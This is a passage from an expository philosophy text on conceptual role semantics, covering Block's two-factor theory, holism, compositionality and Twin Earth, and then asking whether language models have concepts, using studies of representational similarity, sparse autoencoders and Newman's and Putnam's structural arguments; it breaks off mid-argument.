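Roles also seem well suited to explaining behaviour. When Oscar and Twin Oscar are thirsty and go to the lake, their concepts have the same short-arm role, so one explanation covers both trips. But a description of that role already includes what the concept leads people to do, so the explanation tells us something new only if the same role also accounts for other behaviour, such as filling a kettle or closing a window when it rains.

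Another advantage of Block's view is that it lets a child learn to use a new symbol in the right way without first having another symbol with the same meaning. Block learned "momentum" this way, though he claims only that people could learn words like this, not that they always do. His view avoids a problem with Fodor's account of learning. Fodor once argued that people learn a word by forming a hypothesis about its definition. Few words have definitions in simpler terms, so the hypothesis for "zipper" must use a mental symbol that already means the same. ZIPPER would then be innate, which is hard to believe, since humans evolved long before zippers existed.

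### Role, reference and content

Three questions about functional role are easy to confuse: whether a difference in role makes two concepts different, whether a concept's role determines what it refers to, and whether the role is itself a content or only helps to fix one. The word "I" shows that the answers can differ. In Block's example about being run over, the role of "I" distinguishes it from his name. But the rule everyone follows in using "I" does not determine that it refers to Block, and someone who says "I am ill" doesn't seem to be talking about the rule.

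On Block's view, roles distinguish concepts but don't determine reference. He cares less about whether a role is a kind of content. Fodor accused him of a "fallacy of subtraction", meaning that Block took away a content's relations to the world and assumed that what remained was still a content. Taking the colour away from redness doesn't leave a colourless kind of redness. Block answers that he needs only the claim that roles help to determine content, and he doesn't mind if someone wants to keep the word "content" for something else.

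Block is right that the theory can survive without the word. But the question is not purely verbal, because if roles are not contents, the twins at their lakes don't share a belief and only have beliefs that work in the same way. We could still explain both trips, but not by stating something both twins believe, as we usually would.

### Twin Earth and two-factor theories

Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same short-arm role for "water" but refer to different liquids, so short-arm role cannot determine reference. Two-factor theories therefore give each concept two components. The internal component is the concept's short-arm role. The external component, which a causal theory of reference might describe, connects the concept with things in the world. WATER and H2O differ only in their internal components, while Oscar's and Twin Oscar's "water" concepts differ only in their external ones.

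Block uses the external component to answer another of Fodor's objections. Suppose a computer program handles the question "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" by looking for the sentence "Napoleon won at Waterloo" in a certain library book. Fodor said that if that procedure were the meaning of the question, the question would not be about Napoleon. Block agrees that a procedure for handling words does not make them about Napoleon. In a two-factor theory, though, the procedure has to supply only the internal component of meaning, and the external component connects the word "Napoleon" with the man.

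Harman's theory has a single component, a long-arm conceptual role that extends into the world. One difficult case for him is an astronaut from Earth who splashes down in an ocean of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water." Harman accepts Putnam's verdict that the message is false. But the astronaut now sees and swims in XYZ, so a long-arm role that depended only on present causes would make the message true. Harman therefore counts what the word is connected with in normal circumstances. To deal with a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches, he also includes the role of "elm" in the minds of experts. Block thinks that the word "Aristotle" will also require a chain of speakers that goes back to Aristotle. With these additions, he argues, the part of the role outside the skin has become a theory of reference. The part that remains inside is the same as Block's internal component.

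If that is correct, the two versions describe much the same facts. They still differ in that Harman doesn't treat the part of the role inside the skin as a separate component of meaning, so he doesn't have to explain how it fits together with the rest.

Fodor and Lepore pressed that question in a 1992 book, asking what prevents a sentence from having the inferential role of "Water is greenish" and yet being true if and only if 3 is a prime number. People who believed that sentence would expect to see a green tinge in the river, but their belief would be about arithmetic. Block replies that there may be no restriction on which roles go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who thinks sentences have both can ask the same question. His reply is fair up to a point, but someone who says that role and truth conditions together make up a meaning should be able to explain why such a strange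 pair never seems to occur.

Block had suggested a better answer in 1986, arguing that a concept's role determines how it refers, even though it does not determine what it refers to. Suppose we discovered that Moses did none of the things the Bible reports, and was a travelling fig merchant who made up stories about himself. If people would say that Moses did not do those things, they use "Moses" for the man at the origin of the name. If they would say that Moses never existed, they use it for whoever fits the description. How they would reason about such a case is part of the concept's role. In the same way, the role of WATER could require it to refer to the kind of stuff that thinkers have drunk and washed in. That could be H2O or XYZ, depending on the planet, but it could not be the number 3, because nobody can drink or wash in a number.

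This answer depends on what people would say about imaginary cases, and their reactions don't always show how a word works. Block himself recalls that some philosophers used to think there was something wrong with the meaning of "I just drank a glass of H2O." He suspects they were only reacting to the odd mixture of scientific and everyday terms. Even if the answer is right, it explains only why roles and references match in general. We still need a theory of reference to explain why a particular concept refers to H2O.

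### Holism

Suppose Ann infers from a snake's rattling that it is dangerous, and Ben does not. If every inference helps to make a concept the one it is, Ann and Ben have different concepts of rattling, of snakes and of danger. So when Ann says "Rattling snakes are dangerous" and Ben says "No, they aren't", Ben has not denied what Ann said. If Ann later changes her mind, she has not rejected her old belief either, because her concepts have changed as well. Agreement is nearly as hard to explain. Ann and Carl may both accept the sentence, but they are bound to differ in some other belief about snakes, so they do not share the concept of a snake, just as the child and the chemist do not share WATER.

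Philosophers use "holism" for the view that every inference involving a concept helps make it the concept it is. Fodor and Lepore think a role theorist will find holism hard to avoid, and they argue that it implies no two people ever share a belief. In that case, no psychological explanation of behaviour in terms of beliefs could apply to more than one person.

The two-factor theory softens some of these consequences. Ann and Ben both refer to snakes, so they can disagree about what is true of the same animals, even if their concepts have different roles. Block gives a similar answer about Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from an early age. She could not connect water with how it looks or sounds, but she could mean the same as other people by "Water tastes great", mainly because she was talking about the same substance. However, shared reference does not explain why Ann and Carl both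 step back from a rattling snake. The theory can explain this only if their concepts have a similar internal component.

Many role theorists answer that only some inferences make a concept the one it is. Ann's inference from SNAKE to ANIMAL might count, and her inference from RATTLING SNAKE to DANGEROUS might not. The traditional view is that the inferences that count are analytic, or valid because of meaning alone. In the paper that contains the heart and kidney example, Quine argued that people could give up any statement if enough of their other beliefs changed, and that nothing marks some statements as true by meaning. An example from Putnam suggests that we could give up even the inference from CAT to ANIMAL. He imagined discovering that all cats had been robots controlled from another planet. We would probably say that cats had turned out not to be animals, and we would still be thinking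 about cats.

Peacocke instead chooses the inferences that people find compelling without deriving them from anything else, and Paul Horwich, another British philosopher, chooses the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. For AND, the three rules given earlier could qualify under both proposals. Block adds that an inference can help make a concept what it is without being analytic. A narrow content has no truth value until we add the thinker's surroundings, so a basic rule for it does not make any sentence true by meaning alone.

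This avoids Quine's attack on truth by meaning, but it does not show which inferences make a concept the concept it is. Whether some inferences with WATER explain the rest becomes an empirical question. Perhaps a person offers water to guests because she is ready to drink it herself, but she may also have learned that it is safe to drink by watching what people offer their guests. If explanation goes in both directions for most concepts, no small set of inferences will be basic. The basic inferences are easiest to identify for AND, whose uses seem to depend on very few rules.

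Block also suggests that two people's concepts can be more or less similar, just as beliefs can be more or less firm. Researchers can measure one kind of similarity between representations in the vector spaces of neural networks, but there is no settled measure for people. There is also a problem in principle, because saying that Ann's and Carl's SNAKE concepts are similar because both lead to DANGEROUS assumes that Ann and Carl share the concept DANGEROUS, whose role also differs between them. A role theorist could instead compare the two patterns as wholes, using variables in place of concepts, as in the definition of WATER. The comparison would then depend on inputs and outputs that people do share, such as seeing a snake and stepping back.

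### Pet fish and brown cows

Someone who hears that a neighbour has a pet fish may conclude that it lives in a bowl. She would not conclude this about pets in general, most of which are cats and dogs, or about fish in general, most of which live in the sea. So the role of PET FISH seems to include an inference that does not come from the roles of PET and FISH.

This is a problem because the meaning of a phrase should depend only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine, a principle philosophers call compositionality. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), compositionality is the classic explanation of why speakers can understand a practically unlimited number of new sentences, and why anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". But someone might believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing that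 brown things or cows in general are, so the role of "brown cow" does not depend only on the roles of "brown" and "cow". Fodor and Lepore used this example to argue that if meanings are compositional and roles are not, meanings cannot be roles.

Describing roles by probabilities, as the American philosopher Hartry Field did in 1977, doesn't help. On his account, a thought's role consists of the probabilities the thinker would give it, assuming each other thought in turn. Suppose someone believes that there are 1,000 pets and 100,000 fish, that 20 of the pets are fish, and that 19 of these pet fish, and nothing else, live in bowls. For her, the probability that a thing lives in a bowl is 1.9% if it is a pet, 0.019% if it is a fish, and 95% if it is a pet fish. She could not work out the last figure from the first two.

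Role theorists could again reply that only analytic inferences count toward meaning. People can infer that a pet fish is an animal from the meaning of "fish" alone, but inferring that it lives in a bowl depends on their beliefs about pet fish. Fodor and Lepore accept that meaning would then be compositional. But the reply depends on a distinction between analytic and other inferences, and they think Quine showed that there is none. They conclude that one cannot accept conceptual role semantics, compositionality and Quine's view together.

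Block disputes the first step. He points out that inferences go from one whole thought to another, so a single concept has a role only through the thoughts that contain it. If we count the inference from PET FISH to LIVES IN A BOWL, we should also count the inference from FISH to LIVES IN A BOWL IF IT IS A PET. The role of FISH then already contains what we need for PET FISH. The same applies to Field's probabilities, because a thought's role is the whole list of its probabilities on different assumptions, not just the one for fish in general. Block concludes that the real issue is whether to count every inference, which is the question of holism again.

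This reply satisfies the definition of compositionality, since there is a function from the roles of the parts to the role of the whole, but it does not explain what compositionality was meant to explain. A person who has never considered pet lobsters can understand the phrase the first time she hears it. Saying that her concept LOBSTER already included everything she would infer about pet lobsters does little to explain how. Block concedes that holistic roles don't explain how people build new thoughts from familiar parts. He thinks a separate psychological theory should explain this, and that other accounts of meaning need one too. Lewis's functions from worlds to sets, for instance, do not show how anyone works out the meaning of a new phrase. But Block is less well placed to use this defence, since he recommends conceptual role semantics precisely because it suits psychology.

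### Mistaken inferences

People make mistakes with their concepts. They take coyotes for dogs, and some expect a fair coin to land heads after five tails in a row, although heads is no more likely than before. If everything people do with a concept is part of its role, it is hard to see how these could be mistakes. The person who expects heads would have a different concept of chance, and her inference would be part of what makes it that concept.

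A two-factor theorist can say that applying DOG to a coyote is wrong because DOG refers to dogs, though a theory of reference then has to explain why it does not refer to dogs and coyotes together. Appealing to reference doesn't help as easily with inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rules of inference specify what people may infer, whereas a causal role describes what they do infer. Tiredness may affect a person's dispositions so that she believes *P* and believes *Q* but never infers *P and Q*, even though the rules for AND still permit that inference.

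Roles could be defined by how an ideal thinker would reason, but that may be very far from how people reason. Harman calculated that revising degrees of belief by the rules of probability would require keeping track of about a billion conditional probabilities to handle just thirty pieces of evidence. No human could have a concept that required such reasoning. Block says he is unsure whether roles should be ideal or actual, and leaves the question open.

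A less demanding option is to leave out errors, as the law of free fall leaves out air resistance. But physicists can say what air resistance is without first knowing how the body would have fallen, whereas it is harder to say what counts as interference in reasoning without already knowing which concept the person has. Block illustrates this with an example adapted from Kripke. Suppose someone writes "57 + 65 = 5". She may mean addition and have made a mistake. Or she may mean by "+" a function that matches addition for every other pair of numbers but gives 5 for this one, in which case her answer is right.

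We could ask her to check her work. If she changes the answer to 122, she probably meant addition. But she could also make mistakes when she checks, and then we would need to know how she would correct those. Some philosophers doubt that such dispositions could ever establish what she means, because two people might share all of them and still mean different functions by "+". If that is possible, functional role does not determine what "+" means. A theory of reference could not easily explain what does, since functions, unlike the water in a lake, have no effects on anyone.

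## Functional roles inside artificial systems

A person's dispositions are hard to test, because asking her the same question twice may change her answer. With a neural network, researchers can repeat an input as often as they like, record every activation and alter any of them. So if a concept's functional role makes it the concept it is, networks should be the easiest place to find out which concepts a system has and whether two systems share one. But researchers first have to decide which relations make up that role, and research on language models has mostly used relations that are easy to measure.

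### Piantadosi and Hill's argument

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meanings because it never encounters what words refer to. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that many words don't get their meaning from reference. "Justice" has no obvious referent and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, but both are meaningful.

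The longest example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or make them too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. These would all be stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. The concept therefore depends on others, such as PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY. When credit cards became a new way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a credit card.

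If meaning depends on how a system's internal states are related, facts about its training data or design cannot by themselves show that it has no meanings. Piantadosi and Hill also think text is good evidence about the right relations, because people used their concepts when they wrote it. Just as we can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, a model might infer conceptual roles from text. Once it assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters for delivery, it has acquired part of the role of POSTAGE STAMP.

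They claim only that models have some of what people have. "Water" meant something before anyone knew that water is H2O, and the discovery connected the concept with hydrogen and oxygen. They think a model that has never seen water similarly lacks some of the connections in our concept but has others.

Piantadosi and Hill's stamp example does not fully support their conclusion. They argue that reference cannot determine the concept because nobody could have considered every possible stamp, but nobody has considered every horse either, and HORSE still applies to all of them. They also hold that a thinker whose concepts are related in the right way can determine what those concepts refer to. The standard counterexample is Oscar and Twin Oscar, whose concepts are related in the same way even though their WATER concepts refer to different substances. Piantadosi and Hill could reply, as they suggest,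 that reference is an optional part of a concept's role and matters only for some concepts. This view is closer to Harman's long-arm roles than to Block's short-arm ones. But if reference matters for WATER, a model trained only on text may lack an important part of that concept.

### Perception and action

In Block's account, conceptual roles begin with sensory stimulation and end with behaviour. Millière and Buckner object that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. They also doubt that the correlations a model learns by predicting text amount to inferences.

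The small theory of WATER, ICE and STEAM shows why a role's links to perception and action matter. Without the sight of a clear liquid and the act of drinking, all that remains is a pattern in which one thing changes into a second and the second into a third. EGG, CATERPILLAR and BUTTERFLY fit this pattern just as well. A richer pattern would rule them out, but philosophers dispute whether any pattern of relations could be rich enough to settle what the concepts in it are about.

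One could reply that tokens are a language model's sensory input and producing them is its behaviour, so its internal states do have roles of the kind Block described. But these roles have different inputs and outputs from ours. If the sight of water must be able to trigger a concept for it to count as WATER, a model trained only on text lacks that concept, though it may have others.

Many current models also take images as input, so this objection does not apply to them in its original form. Given a photograph of a full glass, such a model can produce the word "water". Many can also use tools by sending commands to other programs, for example to search the web or change a file, and receiving the results as new input. In 2022 Piantadosi and Hill thought that even models trained on images could not simulate how their own behaviour would affect their environment. Tool use now gives models at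 least some feedback on such effects.

A model with a camera and the right software could detect an overflowing bath and shut off the water. But it never gets thirsty or drinks, so one line of the small theory is still false of it. Role theorists have no agreed way to decide whether that line is essential. Helen Keller's case doesn't settle the question, because she did drink water and could feel it on her hands. Giving a model images and tools therefore meets Block's requirement only in part.

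### AND and the AND-gate

Logical concepts seem to avoid this problem, because having the concept AND doesn't require seeing or drinking anything. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a symbol means "and" if it combines in the right way with symbols for true and false, and that a network could learn to combine symbols this way. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) grant that the introduction and elimination rules give "and" its meaning and that language models follow these rules, but deny that a model's "and" expresses conjunction.

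Their reason is that the letters in the rules are placeholders. The rules allow a step from *A* and *B* to *A* & *B*, but they describe reasoning only if *A* and *B* stand for something true or false. An electrical component called an AND-gate has the same structure:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a table of inputs and outputs for "and", 1 could stand for "true", or just as well for a high voltage or a bright lamp. A circuit that lights a lamp when two switches are on does not think that both are on. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if what it joins already has content. In a separate argument, they claim that models lack communicative intentions and that the sentences models produce therefore have no content.

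The gate is even more ambiguous, because the same four rows are the truth table for "or" if 0 stands for "true" and 1 for "false". The rules for the symbol • excluded "or", but only because they concerned what a thinker believes. To apply those rules to a network, we would need to find something in it that plays the role of believing a sentence, rather than just processing or printing it.

A role theorist can answer that the gate has only one very simple pattern, while the sentences that a language model joins with "and" have roles of their own. "It is raining", for example, is connected with umbrellas and wet streets. On this theory, such connections give the sentence its content, and they can do so while the rules give "and" its content, just as Lewis's method defines several concepts together. This is a good reply to the comparison with a circuit, but it means AND is no easier to find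 in a network than WATER, since nobody can establish that a model has AND without also establishing that its other states have content.

### Concepts derived from descriptions

Even if the right relations are enough for meaning, language models may not have learned them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a reverse dictionary. Each prompt contains some descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and ends with a new description and an arrow. After "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the model should produce "moon". Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat", which can express two concepts.

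In the main tests, LLaMA3-70B had to name 1,854 everyday objects from their descriptions. Xu and colleagues also ran the task on 66 other models, and concentrated on models trained only to predict text. LLaMA3-70B gave the right word for 79.5% of descriptions after one example, and for about 89% after 24. In a variation, the prompt included the description being tested with a wrong label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. With more correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

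Xu and colleagues took the activations at the final arrow as the model's representations of the objects. They calculated how similar each was to every other, and compared the results with human judgements. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, served as a baseline:

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings of similarity | 0.78 | 0.46 |
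| Agreement with people on the odd one out of three | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Objects placed in the category people gave them | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Guessing would score 33.3% on the odd-one-out test, and the highest possible score is about 67.7% because people disagree with one another. The model did worst where people had judged by colour or texture. It did well at rating particular features, such as the speed of various animals. Over 52 combinations of category and feature, its ratings had a median correlation of 0.82 with human ratings.

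The study also used brain scans of three people who looked at photographs of 720 of the objects. The activations of LLaMA3-70B, which had learned only from text, partly predicted the activity in many visual areas. They predicted it less completely in the areas that process an image first. In those areas, dimensions based on people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity that the model's activations missed.

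Xu and colleagues think these results support Piantadosi and Hill's claim that predicting text can lead a model to the right conceptual roles. The results are good evidence that text preserves much of how people group ordinary objects. They are weaker evidence about roles, because a role includes inferences, which can hold in only one direction. People infer that a vixen is a fox but not that a fox is a vixen. A table of similarities cannot record this difference, because VIXEN is exactly as similar to FOX as FOX is to VIXEN. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they produce ordinary text.

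### When two networks share a concept

Two networks may both produce sensible sentences about water even though their activations are quite different. In a network whose activations have only two numbers each, WATER might be at (2, 1) and ICE at (2, 3). Rotating the whole space a quarter turn counterclockwise around the origin moves WATER to (−1, 2) and ICE to (−3, 2). Every coordinate changes, but the two points are still 2 apart. If engineers adjusted the next layer to undo the rotation, the network would behave exactly as before. So the coordinates of WATER cannot make it the concept it is, and we have to look at its relations to other points, or to the network's inputs and outputs.

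Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, use rotation to make the same point about word vectors. They add that rotation preserves every measure of similarity they discuss, but it does not preserve city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. The city-block distance between WATER and ICE is 2 at first, and about 2.8 after an eighth of a turn. Straight-line distance does not change, and neither does cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Which relations survive a rotation therefore depends on how we measure them.

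Grindrod and colleagues recommend comparing a word's nearest neighbours. Suppose network A has three numbers in each activation and network B has 300, and that the distances between four of their concepts are as follows:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| WATER and RAIN | 1.0 | 20 |
| WATER and ICE | 2.0 | 10 |
| WATER and TEA | 4.0 | 50 |
| RAIN and ICE | 2.2 | 22 |
| RAIN and TEA | 4.1 | 54 |
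| ICE and TEA | 4.5 | 51 |

The nearest neighbour of WATER is RAIN in network A and ICE in network B, so the networks have nothing in common if we compare only one neighbour. They match perfectly if we compare two, because both lists then contain RAIN and ICE. With a real vocabulary we might compare a hundred neighbours, but we would still have to choose the number and decide how much overlap is enough for a shared concept.

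Fodor and Lepore doubted that anyone could make such choices in a principled way. They were criticizing the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had represented patterns of activity in groups of neurons as points in a space. As Grindrod and colleagues describe the dispute, Fodor and Lepore pointed out that any two things are similar in some respect, so a theory of similar meanings must specify which respects count. If we measure similarity by distance in a space, we would still have to choose the space, because two words can be close in one and far apart in another. We would also need a way to compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions, which distances within one space don't provide.

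The respects in which things are similar matter when choosing a measure of similarity. Xu and colleagues calculated similarity in two standard ways. Comparison with human data suggested that cosine similarity reflected similarity of meaning, while the other measure also reflected association, such as the link between cups and coffee. Either could be the right measure for some purpose, but they give different neighbours.

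In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed comparing networks by the distances between their activations instead of the positions of those activations, and they developed the method in a 2000 article. For each network, one measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then calculates how well the two lists of distances correlate. The method works even if the networks have different numbers of units. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on a single categorization task, with different input encodings and different numbers of units in the middle layer, and found that the networks arrived at similar arrangements of activations.

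When the six distances in the table are ranked from shortest to longest, the correlation between the two networks' rankings is 0.89, where 1 would mean the rankings are identical. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a method of this kind for relating brain activity to computational models. Xu and colleagues used it to compare language models and found that those that did well on the reverse dictionary had similar arrangements, while those that did badly differed from the good ones and from each other.

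This solves the problem of different dimensions, but it doesn't settle which respects count, because the result still depends on the measure of distance. A score for the whole arrangement can also hide a difference in one concept. A and B score 0.89 even though WATER has a different nearest neighbour in each. Studies that compared primate vision with neural networks in this way have reached contradictory conclusions. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that this could happen if researchers wrongly infer a shared mechanism from similar scores.

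The method also requires us to know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell could match activations by giving both networks the same objects to categorize, and in the invented example we match points by their labels. A role theorist who wants relations between concepts alone to determine what concepts are about cannot assume those labels.

### A defence of holism

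A word's vector depends on the words that appear around it throughout the training text, so a change in how people use one word can affect the vectors of many others. Grindrod and colleagues accept that this is a form of holism, but think it is harmless. Fodor and Lepore imagined each dimension as a property, such as blueness, and asked why some properties should be basic. Grindrod and colleagues reply that single dimensions of a language model usually have no such interpretation. The number of dimensions is an engineering choice, and researchers can test its effects.

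They answer the charge of instability by arguing that communication requires similar meanings, not identical ones. Misunderstanding could come only from changes in a word's distances from other words, not from changes in its coordinates. To measure these changes in distance, they built a simple model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500. They also built a more sophisticated model from Wikipedia and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They conclude that distances change as the text grows, but that a word's distances are stable roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use the word.

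This clarifies Block's suggestion that two people's concepts can be more or less similar. But Grindrod and colleagues set aside Fodor and Lepore's complaint about psychological explanation. To explain why Ann and Carl both step back from a rattling snake, we would still need to specify how similar their concepts must be, and in what respects.

Closeness in a vector space is also an imperfect guide to meaning. In the model built from Stein's novel, the word closest to "know" was "understand", with a cosine similarity of 0.952, followed by "it" at 0.943, ahead of "see" and "think". A larger text might well remove this oddity, but distance alone is not enough to tell whether a neighbour is close because of its meaning or because of grammar or style.

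### Features as a fixed stock of concepts

Networks would be easier to compare if they built their concepts from a fixed stock of parts. Two networks would share KING if both built it from the same parts, and we would not need to compare its neighbours. Sparse autoencoders might seem to have found such parts. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers the view that a word's meaning in a language model is a combination of features, so that "king" might combine features for being masculine, royal and a leader.

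One difficulty is that the features change when researchers train an autoencoder to find more of them. A small autoencoder might have a single feature for water, while a larger one has separate features for sea water, bath water and drinking water. Researchers call this feature splitting. An influential early study used an autoencoder with 4,096 features, and the follow-up used several sizes, the largest with 34 million. As Grindrod points out, that is far more than the number of words in the model's vocabulary, so the autoencoder doesn't have to find a small set of basic meanings.

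The training can also favour the wrong features, because it penalizes an autoencoder for using many of them at once. Suppose a text may mention a circle or a square, in red, blue or green. Five features would be enough, two for shapes and three for colours, but a blue square would then activate two of them. With six features, one for each combination, it activates only one. A large autoencoder has room for the extra feature, so it may learn BLUE SQUARE instead of BLUE and SQUARE. Similarly, an autoencoder that already has a feature for the name "Lily" may learn a second one for women's names other than "Lily", which does not seem to be a basic concept.

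Leask and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a single correct list of features, one that is complete and whose members do not divide further. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there, but others improved the smaller autoencoder's performance, which shows that its list had been incomplete. They also trained another autoencoder on the features themselves and found that many features in the larger list were not basic, because they broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

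Leask and Al Moubayed still think autoencoders may be useful, and suggest choosing a size that suits the task. Grindrod considers their argument preliminary because it concerns only two autoencoders, and does not rely on it. But the examples of the blue square and the name "Lily" give a reason to expect the same problem elsewhere.

Grindrod's main objection would apply even if there were a single best list. An autoencoder can reproduce an activation by adding features together, but it doesn't follow that the features are parts of a meaning. Suppose someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. The same column would turn up in many words, and one could rebuild the words from a stock of columns, but the columns would have no meaning. Unlike the columns, many features can be interpreted, but the interpretations are often unhelpful. For the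 word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, one feature was for words that end in "-ing", and the strongest was for forms of "grow", which doesn't tell us what the concept GROW is made of.

Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of relations as words, where they have neighbours of their own. This keeps the holistic picture, provided that the features are countable. But features are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another direction between any two. If every direction counted as a feature, the network would have infinitely many members. Grindrod replies that most directions mean nothing, since we would not expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning.

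That is plausible for salt and air conditioning, but less so for 20 °C and 30 °C, whose midpoint is an ordinary temperature. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, but does not say how a network of separate items should represent them. Researchers could investigate this by adding intermediate directions to a model's activations and reading what it writes.

An experiment with temperatures also suggests that a list of features can miss relations between concepts. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied 18 expressions for forms of water, such as "snow", "icy water" and "steam", along with 131 temperatures in degrees Celsius. For each, they found a vector that steers the output of a small model, Gemma-2-2b, towards that subject when added to the model's activations. They then subtracted one vector from another to get, for example,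 the step from icy water to boiling water, and compared it with the step from 1 °C to 100 °C.

Steps between forms of water and the matching steps between temperatures pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. But the two sets of steps were arranged similarly: if two steps between forms of water resembled each other, the matching steps between temperatures tended to as well. The correlation was 0.62, against an average of 0.31 when Cowley and colleagues paired the expressions with temperatures at random. Comparing features would have missed this, because the 20 most active features for boiling water and the 20 for 100 °C had none in common. A role theorist would count the connection between boiling and 100 °C as part of the role of WATER, and here it seems to lie in the arrangement of the vectors. To show that the arrangement belongs to the role, researchers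 would also have to disturb it and check whether the model makes mistakes about water's boiling point.

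## Whether relations among representations can fix what they are about

Without its links to perception and action, the small theory of WATER, ICE and STEAM also fits EGG, CATERPILLAR and BUTTERFLY. Perhaps this happens only because the pattern is so small. A real thinker has thousands of concepts that resemble one another to different degrees, and there may be only one part of the world with a matching pattern of resemblances. In that case, a system's internal relations could determine what its concepts are about, even if it had never perceived anything.

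### From eight matches to one

Suppose a system has four internal states, A, B, C and D, and all we know about them is how similar they are. Each is at distance 1 from two of the others and further from the third, so the four states form a square. Suppose also that people's similarity judgements put red, yellow, green and blue, in that order, at the corners of a square, though real colours are less regular. We want to pair the states with the colours so that the distances agree.

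There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair four states with four colours. If A is red, its neighbour B must be yellow or blue, and that choice determines the other two colours. A could have been any of the four colours, so 4 × 2 = 8 pairings fit the similarities. They correspond to the eight ways of turning a square or flipping it over. The similarities don't favour any of the eight, so they don't determine whether A is about red or green.

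Fewer pairings are possible if both squares are irregular in the same way. If AB is longer than the other sides, and red is further from yellow than the other neighbouring colours are from each other, then A and B must be paired with red and yellow in one order or the other, which leaves two pairings. If BC also has a length of its own, matching the distance from yellow to green, then only one pairing remains, because B is the only corner where the two unusual sides meet and so must be yellow.

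| Lengths of AB, BC, CD and DA | Pairings that fit |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 |
| 1.2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1.2, 1, 1.4, 1 | 2 |
| 1.2, 1.4, 1, 1 | 1 |

The third row shows that the position of the second change matters. If the opposite side changes instead of an adjacent one, the figure still has left and right halves that we can swap. Size alone doesn't help either, because a row of a million evenly spaced points looks the same from both ends. A structure has a unique match only if it is irregular enough, and the similarities among human concepts are presumably very irregular.

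### Newman's objection

The example assumed that we should compare the states with colours, and that the relation among the colours should be similarity. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the British mathematician Newman (1928) showed how much depends on which relation we choose. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, not its qualities.

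Two systems have the same structure, in Newman's sense, if we can pair their members one to one so that members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. He imagined four people, A, B, C and D. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A and C have never met, and neither have B and D. Four dots on a circle, with lines between neighbours, have the same structure, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

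But any four things have this structure if we may use any relation we like. Take a spoon, a planet, a foal and a lake, and list the pairs spoon–planet, planet–foal, foal–lake and lake–spoon. This list counts as a relation under Russell's own definition. So the claim that some relation gives the world a certain structure means only that the world contains enough things. The match in the last row of the table is no longer unique either. With a suitable list of distances, all 24 pairings with the colours fit, and so do 24 pairings with the spoon, the planet, the foal and the lake.

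Newman answered the objection that the list is not a real relation by pointing out that it is easy to find real relations that connect the same things. If one of four events is named with a Roman letter and the other three with Greek letters, "having names from different alphabets" is a real, though trivial, relation between the first event and each of the others. Requiring the relation to be important doesn't help Russell, because on his view we know nothing about it except which things it connects. Newman concluded that Russell would have to admit that we know at least one relation directly, such as being close together in space and time.

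One reply to Newman's objection is to specify the relation in advance. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023) makes this reply for language models. It compares nearest-neighbour relations in two sets of vectors, and agreement between the sets is not trivial. Newman allowed that a claim about the structure of a given relation can be informative. But the reply works because the researcher chose the relation, whereas a system's internal relations would have to determine what it represents without a researcher's help.

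### The permutation argument

An argument in Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) suggests that a thinker cannot choose the relation by naming it, for example by saying that she means similarity in colour, because the words that name relations can also be reinterpreted.

Suppose a mare named Bess is standing in a field. Let *p* be a permutation, a rule that takes each thing in the world to exactly one thing, with nothing left out. This one swaps Bess with a certain teapot and the field with the moon, and leaves everything else where it is. We now reinterpret the whole language at once:

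- A name that stood for *x* now stands for *p*(*x*).
- A general term that applied to *x* now applies to *p*(*x*).
- A relational term that held between *x* and *y* now holds between *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*).

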